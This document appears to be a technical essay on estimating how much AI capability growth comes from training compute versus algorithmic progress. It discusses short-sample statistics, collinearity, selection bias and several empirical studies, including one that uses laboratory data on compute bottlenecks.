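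The method also shows how little long-run information a short series contains. If "long run" means cycles of more than eight years, then twelve years of data give q = 3. The researcher has three numbers for capability and three for compute, whether the original data were yearly or monthly. Regressing one set on the other leaves two degrees of freedom, and the 5% threshold for the t-statistic is 4.3. Adding algorithmic efficiency as a second explanatory series leaves one degree of freedom and raises the threshold to 12.7. With 70 years of data there would be 17 averages, and the threshold with one explanatory series would be 2.1.

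These thresholds assume that slow deviations from the long-run relation are stationary. Allowing for unit roots, or for persistence between the two, widens the intervals. For AI, the method will therefore usually give a very wide interval. This probably reflects the information in the series fairly, and better than a narrow interval that depends on having chosen the right lags.

### Bayesian priors

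A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to a range of values, and updates it with the data. This is useful for short series because a prior can rule out absurd results. For example, if the researcher considers it very unlikely that capability closes less than 10% of a gap each year, the multiplier no longer grows without limit.

The drawback is that the answer depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the yearly series give an estimate of 9 for the compute slope k, with a standard error of 6. A researcher whose prior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 would end up with a mean of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so the data would hardly change either. Another researcher, whose prior has the same mean but a standard deviation of 6, would end up with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 4.2.

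An analysis can be done correctly and still get nearly all its information from the prior, so readers need to know what the prior was based on. The result is useful if the prior came from experiments that trained the same kind of model at different sizes, but if it came from an impression of how fast AI has improved, the analysis counts the yearly series twice. Readers also need to know the basis for any prior on whether the series have unit roots, since twelve observations will do little to change that prior. Reporting the result under several priors shows which conclusions depend on the choice of prior.

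### Why a negative result is weak evidence

If a researcher applies a well-designed test with correct thresholds to twelve years of AI data and finds no relation, how strongly this counts as evidence against one depends on the test's power.

A test with a size of 5% and a power of 20% gives a negative result in 95% of cases without a long-run link between compute and capability, and in 80% of cases with one. For someone who began by thinking a link was as likely as not, a negative result lowers the probability of a link from 50% to 46% (0.80/(0.80 + 0.95)). If the power were 96%, as in the easier simulations with 50 observations, the same result would lower it to 4%.

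Low power also weakens the evidence from positive results. If a test has 20% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a significant result raises the probability of a link from 50% to 80%. With critical values meant for long samples, the false-positive rate can be 11%, in which case the probability rises only to 65%.

The 20% is only an assumption, but the typical statistics of 1.5 to 2.0 suggest that power at twelve observations is low unless capability returns to its long-run relation very quickly. An interval for k is more informative than the test result. An interval from −1 to 12 index points, for example, would mean the data are consistent with compute having no effect, but also with a tenfold increase in compute adding 28 points.

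## Why steady growth hides the separate effects of compute and algorithms

More years of data would narrow that interval, but not by much if compute and algorithms kept growing at steady rates. A regression separates the effects of two causes by comparing periods when one changed and the other didn't, and there are few such periods when both grow steadily.

### One slope, two unknowns

Suppose ln T rises by g_T a year and ln A by g_A. The working equation, C = a + k(ln T + ln A), then gives

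C(t) = constant + k(g_T + g_A)t

Capability follows a straight line, and apart from its starting level the only thing to learn from a straight line is its slope. Call the slope s. Compute records supply g_T, which leaves one equation for two unknowns:

g_A = s/k − g_T

Say capability rises by 15 ECI points a year and training compute grows fivefold, so that g_T is ln 5, or 1.61. As with the values of A inferred earlier, every choice of k fits the past exactly:

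| Assumed k | g_A | Algorithmic factor per year | Compute's share of growth in ln(A × T) | Yearly gain if compute stopped growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 6.5 | 0.70 | 2 | 70% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 8.5 | 43% | 8.6 |
| 3 | 3.39 | 30 | 32% | 10.2 |

The last column assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without more compute. The projections for what would happen if compute stopped growing differ by up to 10 points a year across rows. Lowering k from 4 to 3 more than triples the yearly algorithmic factor.

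An independent measurement of A would help only if we assume that compute and algorithms have the same slope. If the slopes can differ, the data determine only the sum k₁g_T + k₂g_A, and that single number isn't enough to find both k₁ and k₂.

A common shortcut is to leave algorithms out and regress capability on ln T alone. The slope is then

s/g_T = k(1 + g_A/g_T)

which is 9.3 in every row of the table. If the true k is 4, this is 2.3 times too high, because compute gets the credit for everything algorithms did. The regression would fit beautifully. It would even forecast well for as long as algorithms and compute kept growing in the same proportion, and it would fail when compute changed course by itself.

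### How collinearity inflates the error

Compute doesn't grow at a perfectly constant rate, so a regression of capability on ln T and a time trend, with the trend standing in for algorithms, does produce an estimate of k. Its precision depends on r, the correlation between ln T and time. Writing x for ln T and σ for the typical distance of capability from the fitted relation, the variance of the estimate is

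σ²/Σ(x − x̄)² × 1/(1 − r²)

The first part is the variance if compute were unrelated to time. The second part, 1/(1 − r²), is the variance inflation factor. This table applies the formula to twelve years of fivefold growth, with σ at 2 index points:

| r | Variance inflation factor | Standard error multiplied by | Standard error of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.33 |
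| 0.99 | 50 | 7.1 | 0.74 |
| 0.9995 | 1,000 | 32 | 3.3 |

A standard error of 0.74 leaves the algorithmic factor very uncertain. If the estimate of k is 4, the 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 5.7, which corresponds to algorithmic factors from about 125 a year down to about 3.

Even an r of 0.99 is too low for a series as steady as the five-year example, where the typical shock was 0.2. Over twelve years of fivefold growth, shocks of that size around a fixed trend give an r of about 0.9995. The interval for k then runs from roughly −3 to 11, although the same data give the total slope of 15 points a year to within about 0.4.

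Collinearity by itself doesn't bias the estimate, and the large standard error correctly reflects the uncertainty. But a researcher who responds to that error by dropping the trend brings back the inflated slope of 9.3.

Errors in the compute data bias the estimates, and collinearity makes the bias much worse. Suppose the true departures of ln T from its trend have a typical size of 0.2, and the estimates of ln T contain independent errors with a typical size of 0.3, or about 35%. Once the regression includes the time trend, it estimates k only from the measured departures, whose variance of 0.13 is 0.04 from real variation and 0.09 from error. The estimate of k therefore shrinks to 0.04/0.13 of its true value, from 4 to about 1.2. The time trend absorbs the difference, and the formula for g_A then gives algorithmic progress of a factor of about 40,000 a year.

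### The same problem in learning curves

Economists who study technology ran into this problem with learning curves, which relate the cost of a product to the total number of units made so far. In Nordhaus (2014), *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, cumulative output grows at rate g and cost falls at the rate

p = h + bg

where b is the true effect of experience and h covers every other source of falling costs, such as research or inventions from other industries. A researcher who attributes the whole decline to experience estimates p/g, which is b + h/g. This is the regression on compute alone in another setting, with experience in the place of compute.

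Nordhaus adds that lower prices raise demand, so output growth itself depends on technology:

g = εp + z

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand and z is growth in demand from population and income. Solving the two equations gives an error in the learning coefficient of h(1 − bε)/(εh + z), which is positive whenever bε is below 1. Suppose an industry has no learning, its costs fall 3% a year for other reasons, z is 4% and ε is 1. Output then grows 7% a year, and the estimated coefficient is 3/7, or 0.43. Each doubling of cumulative output would appear to cut costs by 26%.

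In tests on aggregate and industry data, the estimated learning coefficients changed with the specification. Nordhaus is most worried about policy models, which select technologies with high learning coefficients for early production. If the coefficients are too high, the models understate the cost. Someone planning a larger training run with an inflated k would make the same mistake.

Separating the two effects requires a change in output that technology didn't cause. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used the Second World War as such a natural experiment, but training compute has had no comparable shock.

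### The estimate from 231 language models

The original estimate for language models partly avoids this problem by using individual models instead of yearly records. Models from the same year can differ greatly in size, and therefore in compute.

The method comes from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), which applied it to image classifiers and found that algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too little data to estimate the level of algorithms separately for each year, and they warn against reading their result as evidence that the pace was constant.

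Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and their own evaluations. About 231 had all the information they needed: parameters, size of the training set, publication date and score on one of three standard collections of text. The models date from 2012 to 2023 and span more than eight orders of magnitude in compute. The score is the loss, L, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. Their preferred equation is

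L = P·e^(−pY)/N^α + Q·e^(−qY)/D^β

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and Y is the number of years since a reference date. The first term is the part of the loss due to having too small a model, and the second is the part due to having too little data. P and Q differ between the three text collections. Better algorithms shrink both terms over time, at rates p and q.

A year of progress in the first term does as much as raising ln N by p/α, and in the second as much as raising ln D by q/β. Since training compute is about 6ND, the two add up:

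g_A = p/α + q/β

With their estimates, this is 0.004/0.068 + 0.036/0.040, or about 0.96 a year. Resampling the data gave a median doubling time for effective compute of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or growth by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.4). Korinek and McKelvey take their threefold yearly gain from this estimate.

Neither p nor q differs significantly from zero. In resamples where one is high, the other is low, so the data determine the combined rate much better than its parts.

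The result also depends on modelling choices. In the NeurIPS conference version, the preferred model gives 6.1 months, with a 90% interval from 3.3 to 11.3, and pooling all the model structures gives 7.5 months, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 22.5. (A chart in that version swaps the two medians.) In the earlier version, when Ho and colleagues kept only the non-transformer models, about half the sample, the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, which is too wide to be informative.

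Extrapolating the estimated rate from 2014 to 2023 gives algorithmic progress equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. On a log scale, compute accounts for a little under 60% of the combined growth. Ho and colleagues note that no pair of models in the data shows an algorithmic gain anywhere near 22,000-fold, and that developers tended to introduce better algorithms and larger scale at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Using data on individual models therefore reduces the collinearity but doesn't eliminate it.

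### When developers choose their own compute

The equation also assumes that everyone training a model in a given year has equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some developers have better algorithms than others, and that developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work in smaller experiments. The amounts of compute and data therefore depend on the quality of the algorithms, which a researcher fitting the equation can't observe.

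Whitfill makes the argument precise for a simplified case in which only data limits performance:

ln L = constant − β ln D − qY − βε

Here ε is the hidden advantage of a developer's algorithms over the average for that year. A regression that leaves it out gives, in a large sample,

estimated β = β(1 + Cov(ln D, ε)/V)

where V is the variance of ln D around its time trend. If developers with better algorithms use more data, the regression credits data with improvements that came from the algorithms. The estimated β is too high, less of the improvement is left for the passage of time, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, q/β, is too low. If developers with better algorithms use less data, everything reverses and the rate is too high.

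Whitfill's theorem gives this result under four conditions: datasets have grown over time, more data reduces the loss, algorithms have improved, and the covariance between data and hidden quality is not so negative that it outweighs V. The first three are hard to dispute. The fourth rules out selection strong enough to make the estimated effect of data negative.

The direction of selection is harder to establish. Firms with the biggest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make the covariance positive. But a firm with superior algorithms might lead the market with a modest training run and see no reason to pay for a bigger one, which would make the covariance negative. Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dataset sizes and dates and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and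 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much the simulation assumes developers differ.

Collinearity also makes the V in the formula small, so steady growth amplifies selection bias as well as random error. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and hidden quality has a standard deviation of 0.3. The estimated β is 10% too high if ln D varies around its trend by 1.5, as it might in a large collection of models, but 75% too high if ln D varies by only 0.2, as in a smooth yearly series.

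Whitfill offers suggestive evidence of the size of the error by comparing the β of about 0.04 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* with values around 0.37 from experiments that hold algorithms fixed. Dividing by a β nine times too small would overstate the rate of progress ninefold. He calls the comparison a first pass and notes that the two figures could differ for many other reasons.

Selection can't plausibly explain the whole gap, even in his own equation. The equation and the regression must both match the average yearly fall in ln L, which is β times the yearly growth of ln D, plus q. If datasets doubled every year, the regression's estimates would put that fall at 0.04 × 0.69 + 0.036, or about 0.064. With a β of 0.37, dataset growth alone would lower ln L by about 0.26 a year, four times as much, so q would have to be negative, meaning that algorithms got worse.

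A mismatch in definitions probably contributes. The experimental figure measures how fast the loss approaches a floor that no model can beat, while the preferred equation has no floor. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because adding a floor barely changed their exponents. They think the range of model sizes in their data matters more. The theorem still gives reason to distrust the estimate, but the factor of nine can't be used to correct it.

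### Progress that depends on scale

Experiments avoid selection bias because the researcher decides how much compute each algorithm gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025; figures here are from a later revision), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from individual innovations.

Researchers started with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

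| Innovation | Older version | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 |

The combined gain from these changes is smaller than the product of their separate gains. Reversing four of the post-2017 changes together reduced the gain by a factor of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 expected from the separate results. Moving from an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017, to the modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain at this scale, compared with an expected 21.7. The total stayed under 100 even with generous estimates from other studies for better data, better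 ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of up to 29 million. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the best loss at each level of compute, T, and fitted a curve to the remainder. The remaining loss fell as T^(−0.067) for LSTMs, T^(−0.089) for a 2017-style transformer and T^(−0.093) for a modern one. The optimiser and the other post-2017 changes made little difference to the exponent, but the switch from LSTMs to transformers changed it a lot.

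To match a 2017-style transformer trained with compute T, an LSTM needs compute proportional to T^(0.089/0.067), or T^1.33. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as T^0.33 and roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The advantage was modest in the small experiments but is enormous when extrapolated to a large 2023 training run.

They also calculated a second gain that depends on scale. In 2020 an influential study led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. In 2022 the Chinchilla study showed that they should increase data as fast as model size. Following the older advice wastes more compute the larger the run.

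At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the figure used for 2023, the reconstructed gain over an LSTM is 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The first two depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the logarithm of the gain. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold.

This is why they attribute much of the apparent progress over time to compute. If nobody had invented anything after the transformer and compute had grown by 4.1 times a year, the trend they use for notable models, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM would still have risen by about 59% a year. Their own figure, for modern transformers with mixture of experts, is about 63%. But the rate depends entirely on the reference algorithm. Compared with an ordinary modern transformer, the same sequence of models has a constant twofold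 advantage, so the rate of algorithmic progress is zero.

### Objections to the compute reading

By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer run used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure requires extrapolating to about 65,000 times as much compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 with the curves held in place at 10^16 FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million without that anchor. Scale-dependent changes provided most of the gain in every case, but the upper figures would leave no progress to attribute to other innovations, while the lower ones would leave a great deal.

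The exponents could be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and never put the same effort into LSTMs, so better settings at each size might narrow the gap between the two. They also cite experiments by Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and Bansal and colleagues in 2022 that found little change in exponents across architectures, though other work on speech found steeper scaling for transformers.

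Ho and colleagues tried versions of their equation in which the exponents differ or change over time. These predicted held-out models about as well as the preferred version (R² of 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.91), so the historical data don't show which version is right.

Data quality is a bigger omission. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it, and they cite a September 2026 piece by Patel and Han, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. If Patel and Han are right, a reconstruction based mainly on architecture leaves out the largest source of recent gains.

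Comparisons between transformers are perhaps the strongest evidence against the view that compute explains nearly everything. Ho and colleagues found that the compute later models needed to match three transformers, Megatron-LM, GPT-2 and Gopher, halved every 15, 6 and 7 months respectively. The catch-up estimates for 2023 to 2025 also show rapid declines. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs can't explain these declines, because the later models reached an old level of performance with less compute, not more. Better data, distillation and training after the main run are likelier causes, and the experiments cover none of the three.

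The findings are therefore more persuasive about 2012 to 2023 than about the years since. They give good reason to think that, in the earlier period, a few inventions mattered most and growing compute magnified their effects.

### What scale dependence does to the working equation

A simple way to allow for gains that depend on scale is to split algorithmic progress into a part that grows with compute and a part that grows with time:

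ln A = m ln T + ht

For the switch from LSTMs to 2017-style transformers, m is about 0.33. The working equation becomes

C = a + k(1 + m)ln T + kht

where k is now the compute slope of the old reference algorithm. A regression on steady series still sees only the total slope, k[(1 + m)g_T + h], so there are three unknowns instead of two.

The effect on a forecast depends on which models k was estimated from. In the first table's row with k at 6.5, capability still gains 4.5 points a year after compute stops growing. If 6.5 is the slope for LSTMs and m is 0.33, about three quarters of the supposed algorithmic progress needs growing compute, and the gain without that growth is only 1.1 points a year. But if 6.5 comes from transformers trained at different sizes, the gain is still 4.5 points, because 6.5 already equals k(1 + m) and adding the scale effect again would count it twice.

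In the extreme case, h is zero and all algorithmic progress depends on scale. The slope of 9.3 from the regression on compute alone would then be the correct slope for the new algorithm, and progress would stop when compute stopped growing. Steady yearly series would look the same in this case as in one where compute has a slope of 3 and algorithms improve thirtyfold every year independently of scale.

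Even a slope from current models may miss one effect of slower compute growth. An innovation whose benefits increase with scale can look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute could therefore keep researchers from recognising such innovations. In that case h would depend on how fast compute grows, and the gain of 4.5 points a year would shrink as researchers found fewer new algorithms.

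## Adding evidence from outside the yearly series

When growth is steady, a yearly regression yields only one slope for two unknowns, so separating the effect of compute from that of algorithms requires at least one number from another source. Researchers have looked for that number in families of models, large collections of models, national accounts and company records. For a related problem, they have looked at wartime factories.

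### One training recipe at several sizes

The most direct way to measure k is to compare models that one developer trained with the same algorithms and data but different amounts of compute. Algorithmic efficiency is then the same for all of them, so a line fitted to capability against ln T has slope k. It doesn't matter how compute and algorithms moved together over the years. Selection bias is also much smaller, because the developer used a single recipe for the whole family.

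In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues did this with three generations of Meta's Llama models, the only families with enough data. Each family had four models. The average slope of 0.168 gave their central estimate of algorithmic progress, a factor of 6 a year. The separate slopes give quite different answers, and so do two regressions that ignore families and use every model with a compute estimate:

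| Source of k | k | Yearly rise in b | Algorithmic factor per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7 to 50) |
| All models, compute only | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7 (1.1 to 6.5) |
| All models, compute and a time trend | about 0.12 | 0.37 | 20 (7 to 40) |

As before, b is the part of capability that compute doesn't explain. The k in the last row follows from the other two figures in that row.

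The intervals for the Llama families allow for error in the trend of b but treat k as exact. This understates the uncertainty, because a line fitted to four points leaves only two degrees of freedom. The overall range of 1 to 50 runs from the lowest end of these intervals to the highest, so it covers the disagreement between families but not the error in each family's slope. The central estimate also depends on the order of the arithmetic, since averaging the three slopes first gives a factor of 6, while averaging the three factors gives about 10.

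Much of the spread comes from the Llama 3.1 family. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of its low slope but can't explain it. Distillation could be the cause, but as far as they know Meta didn't distil the smaller models. They kept the family because they had no strong reason to drop it.

The regression on compute alone has the narrowest interval for k, 0.19 to 0.24, but it is probably the least trustworthy because it omits algorithms and so overstates k. Adding a time trend cuts the implied k by almost half and raises the algorithmic factor from 2.7 to 20, but errors in the compute figures may then make the estimate of k too low.

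Ho and colleagues also checked their result in two ways that don't use k. First, they divided models into narrow bands of capability and measured how fast the compute needed to enter each band fell. Across ten bands, it fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The bands overlap, and the two highest values, 300 and 400, come from neighbouring bands. Short gaps between releases can also produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which works out at a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, a year.

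For the second check, they compared models with nearly equal training compute and measured how fast capability rose. The results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year. Their median was about 0.4, compared with 0.3 from the main method. The medians of both checks are close to the main estimates, but the individual results are too scattered to narrow the range.

The weakest assumption is that k is the same for every recipe. If some innovations raise k, as the switch from LSTMs to transformers may have done, a slope estimated from Llama models doesn't apply to models built differently. Ho and colleagues couldn't test this because they had too few frontier models at widely different levels of compute.

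### What two values of k imply

The Rosetta Stone scale and the ECI use the same method but different units. On the Rosetta Stone scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. If that corresponds to 15 ECI points, one unit is about 27 points. Comparing the two models that anchor the ECI gives a similar figure, between 24 and 29, depending on the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lowest and highest Llama slopes, 0.12 and 0.20, are then about 3.3 and 5.5 ECI points.

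Both values are defensible, and the yearly series fit them equally well. With capability rising by 15 points a year and compute growing fivefold, they imply:

| | k = 3.3 | k = 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic factor per year | 19 | 3.1 |
| Compute's share of the yearly gain | 35% | 59% |
| Yearly gain if compute only doubled each year | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| Yearly gain if compute stopped growing | 9.7 | 6.2 |

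The last two rows assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate. The uncertainty in k makes the algorithmic factor differ sixfold between the columns, so a single figure for that factor would be misleading. But the same uncertainty changes the forecast for a moderate slowdown in compute by only 2 points, because most of the recent growth continues in both columns.

Even without the Llama families, a few weak assumptions limit k. If algorithms haven't got worse, k can't exceed 15/1.61, or 9.3, since compute alone would then explain the whole trend. The catch-up rates for 2023 to 2025 provide a lower limit, because they come from comparing the compute of different models and don't require a value for k. If progress at the frontier is no faster than catch-up, the median catch-up factor of 16 a year implies that

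k ≥ 15/(ln 5 + ln 16) = 3.4

With the weighted average of 57, the limit is 2.7. Econometricians call this approach partial identification. The researcher reports every value consistent with the data and a few credible assumptions, rather than adding assumptions until only one value remains.

The range of 2.7 to 9.3 isn't a confidence interval. Its limits come from estimates that have their own errors, and a range that included those errors would be somewhat wider. Values in the middle also aren't necessarily more likely than values near the ends. A researcher who wants probabilities needs a prior for k, and the Llama slopes are a reasonable basis for one.

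### Many models in each period

Another way round the steady trends is to compare models released at about the same time. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, and corrected them for guessing. Their equation is

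ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + β log₁₀T + period effect + company effect + model effect

The period effect captures whatever improved all models released in the same nine to twelve months. The company effect captures a developer's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title, and the model effect is what remains. The estimate of β therefore comes mainly from comparing models that the same company released in the same period with different amounts of compute. Compute varied widely among these models, with the one at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as the one at the 5th.

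Including company effects also reduces the selection bias that Whitfill described, but it removes only the part of a developer's advantage that stays constant. Within a company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th, so much hidden quality remains that could be related to compute.

The estimated β is 0.789, with a standard error of 0.192, which means that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. The period effect for the last period, compared with the first, is 0.692. To convert it into compute, Mertens and colleagues divide it by β:

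10^(0.692/0.789) = 7.5

Matching a late model's score with the methods of the first period would have taken 7.5 times the compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the rate is a factor of about 3.5 a year. But the middle period has an effect of 0.702, slightly larger than the last period's. Taken literally, these estimates imply that all the shared progress happened between the first and second periods. The standard errors are large enough for this to be noise, but a yearly rate based on these three periods is weak evidence of whether progress was steady.

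Mertens and colleagues then use the equation to explain two changes, measured in log-odds. The best score rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, and the compute that major developers needed to score at least 15% fell from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| Contribution | Best score | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
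| Company effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model effect | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, which accounts for more than the whole gain. The model effect is negative because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected from its compute. For small models, compute fell 50-fold while the score stayed about the same, and shared progress and company techniques made up the difference in roughly equal parts. Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale drives progress at the frontier, and that better techniques mainly let smaller models match older results.

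The frontier result depends heavily on using one slope for models of all sizes. When Mertens and colleagues fit the equation to the ten major developers alone and split their models at the median compute, β is 1.096 for the smaller half and 0.467 for the larger half. GPT-4.5 belongs with the larger models. At a slope of 0.467, the 5,000-fold increase in compute contributes 1.7 instead of 2.9, or about two thirds of the gain. The larger half also has a period effect of 0.799, so the factor for shared progress becomes

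10^(0.799/0.467) = 51

The same dataset and equation therefore support a factor of 7.5 or 51, depending on which models are used to estimate the slope. The lower slope is also questionable, because it comes from only 61 models and errors in the compute figures, which are worst for large closed models, would bias it downwards. The true slope at the frontier could plausibly be anywhere between the two estimates.

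Mertens and colleagues also tested whether the slope β changed over time, which bears on the Rosetta Stone paper's assumption that k is constant. The slope was 0.160 higher in the last period than in the first, with a standard error of 0.193. This difference isn't statistically significant, but the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about 80%, so the test is weak evidence either way.

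The compute figures for 16 of the models, including GPT-4.5, are estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If the one for GPT-4.5 were ten times too high, compute's contribution to the best score would drop from 2.9 to 2.1. Without these 16 models, the last record belongs to DeepSeek V3, with a score of 73.2%, and compute contributes 1.5 of a rise of about 1.8. (The published table gives the rise as 2.5, which matches the GPT-4.5 comparison but not these scores.)

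Some of the apparent efficiency of small models probably comes from compute that the data leave out. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down and distilling a much larger model, and in the equation, that model's contribution counts as part of Nvidia's secret sauce. Mertens and colleagues define secret sauce to include the use of such teacher models, but a developer without a large model to start from couldn't match the result with so little compute.

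The sample of 809 models is also less varied than its size suggests. It relies on a public leaderboard where 770 of the models with usable data derive from 211 base models, and each variant gets the token count of its base model. Clustering the standard errors by developer helps, but many observations still share a training run with others.

The main results exclude reasoning models because their training compute doesn't include the compute they use when answering. Adding ten of them made frontier progress appear less dependent on scale, although compute was still the largest contributor. In Ho and colleagues' data, which end in 2025, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The conclusion that compute explains 80% to 90% of frontier performance therefore applies only to non-reasoning models, which had stopped advancing the frontier by then.

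### A parameter from national accounts

When a series has only ten or twenty points, another option is to take the important parameter from other data and use the series only to estimate a level. Douglas and Verstyuk did this with their exponent of 0.2 for computing power. They argue that with such a small sample, a model should have as few free parameters as possible, and theirs has one per series.

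They set the exponent, α, equal to the share of research organisations' value added that doesn't go to wages, using 2017 figures. This is valid if markets are competitive and firms choose the cheapest combination of computing power and researchers, because each input's exponent then equals its share of the value of output. The same calculation for the whole American economy gives 0.45.

Douglas and Verstyuk compared the model with six series. One is their Aggregate State of the Art (ASOTA) index, which combines records on 8,858 task-dataset pairs. It rises when a record improves or researchers introduce a new task, so it can keep growing after individual benchmarks reach their maximum.

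| Series | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 26 | 0.88 |
| AI patents | 25 | 0.93 |
| Chess program ratings | 22 | 0.79 |
| ASOTA index | 14 | 0.73 |
| Image classification | 12 | 0.66 |
| Language modelling | 9 | 0.71 |

These values look respectable, but R² is a forgiving measure for a series with a strong trend. Suppose the logarithm of a series rises steadily at rate h, without any noise, and the model predicts a rise at rate m. If the researcher adjusts only the level, then

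R² = 1 − (1 − m/h)²

On a noise-free series, a model that predicts half the true growth rate still gets an R² of 0.75. The four performance measures in the table have R² values of 0.66 to 0.79, which a model would get on such series if it captured only 42% to 54% of their growth. Noise must explain some of the shortfall in the real series, but Douglas and Verstyuk note that the benchmarks grew considerably faster than papers and patents over the full period.

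Because α came from other data, the model could have fit badly. If output were proportional to computing power, the model would predict that output doubles every two years, and the formula gives that prediction an R² of −15 against a series that doubles every ten years. The results are therefore good evidence that research output doesn't rise one for one with computing power. They don't distinguish an α of 0.2 from 0.1 or 0.3 with much confidence, and they don't show that output would fall behind if computing power stopped growing.

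The model also assumes that AI research uses a constant share of all computing power, which is hard to believe for recent years. Douglas and Verstyuk point out that Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. With an α of 0.2, a sixfold rise in AI's share would multiply output by only 6^0.2, or about 1.4, while a measure that doubles every three years, as some of the benchmarks do, rises 16-fold over those twelve years.

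They get a better fit to the benchmarks by assuming that computing power for AI research grew as fast as the training compute of milestone models, which doubled every six months from 2010 to 2022. With an α of 0.2, those 24 doublings raise output by a factor of 2^4.8, or 28. With total computing power, which doubled every two years, the factor is 2.3. The imported α is the same in both cases, so whether the model explains progress on benchmarks depends mostly on which compute series it uses.

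The value of α is also uncertain. Douglas and Verstyuk say 0.2 could be an upper bound, because the calculation attributes to computing power everything that doesn't go to wages, including energy's contribution. But 0.2 could easily be too low for today's AI companies. Under the same theory, a developer that spends more on compute than on researchers has an α above 0.5, so the 2017 accounts of ordinary research firms may not be a good guide to such a company.

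### Comparing laboratories

Whether a compute slowdown would also slow algorithmic progress depends on how easily researchers can make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, from data on four developers. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a developer that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ%.

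If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough extra research effort can make up for a fixed supply of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and additional researchers eventually have too few experiments to work with. This matters greatly for the claim that AI research can accelerate itself. Even if AI systems could do all the work of human researchers, with σ below 1 and hardware fixed, growth could become explosive only if each improvement in algorithms made the next proportional improvement easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

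Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 firm-years. The baseline equation is

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

where K is research compute, H is headcount, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The alternative version assumes that what researchers need is experiments near the scale of the leading models. These become more expensive as models grow, so the equation adds the logarithm of training compute on the right. The table gives estimates of σ with standard errors in brackets.

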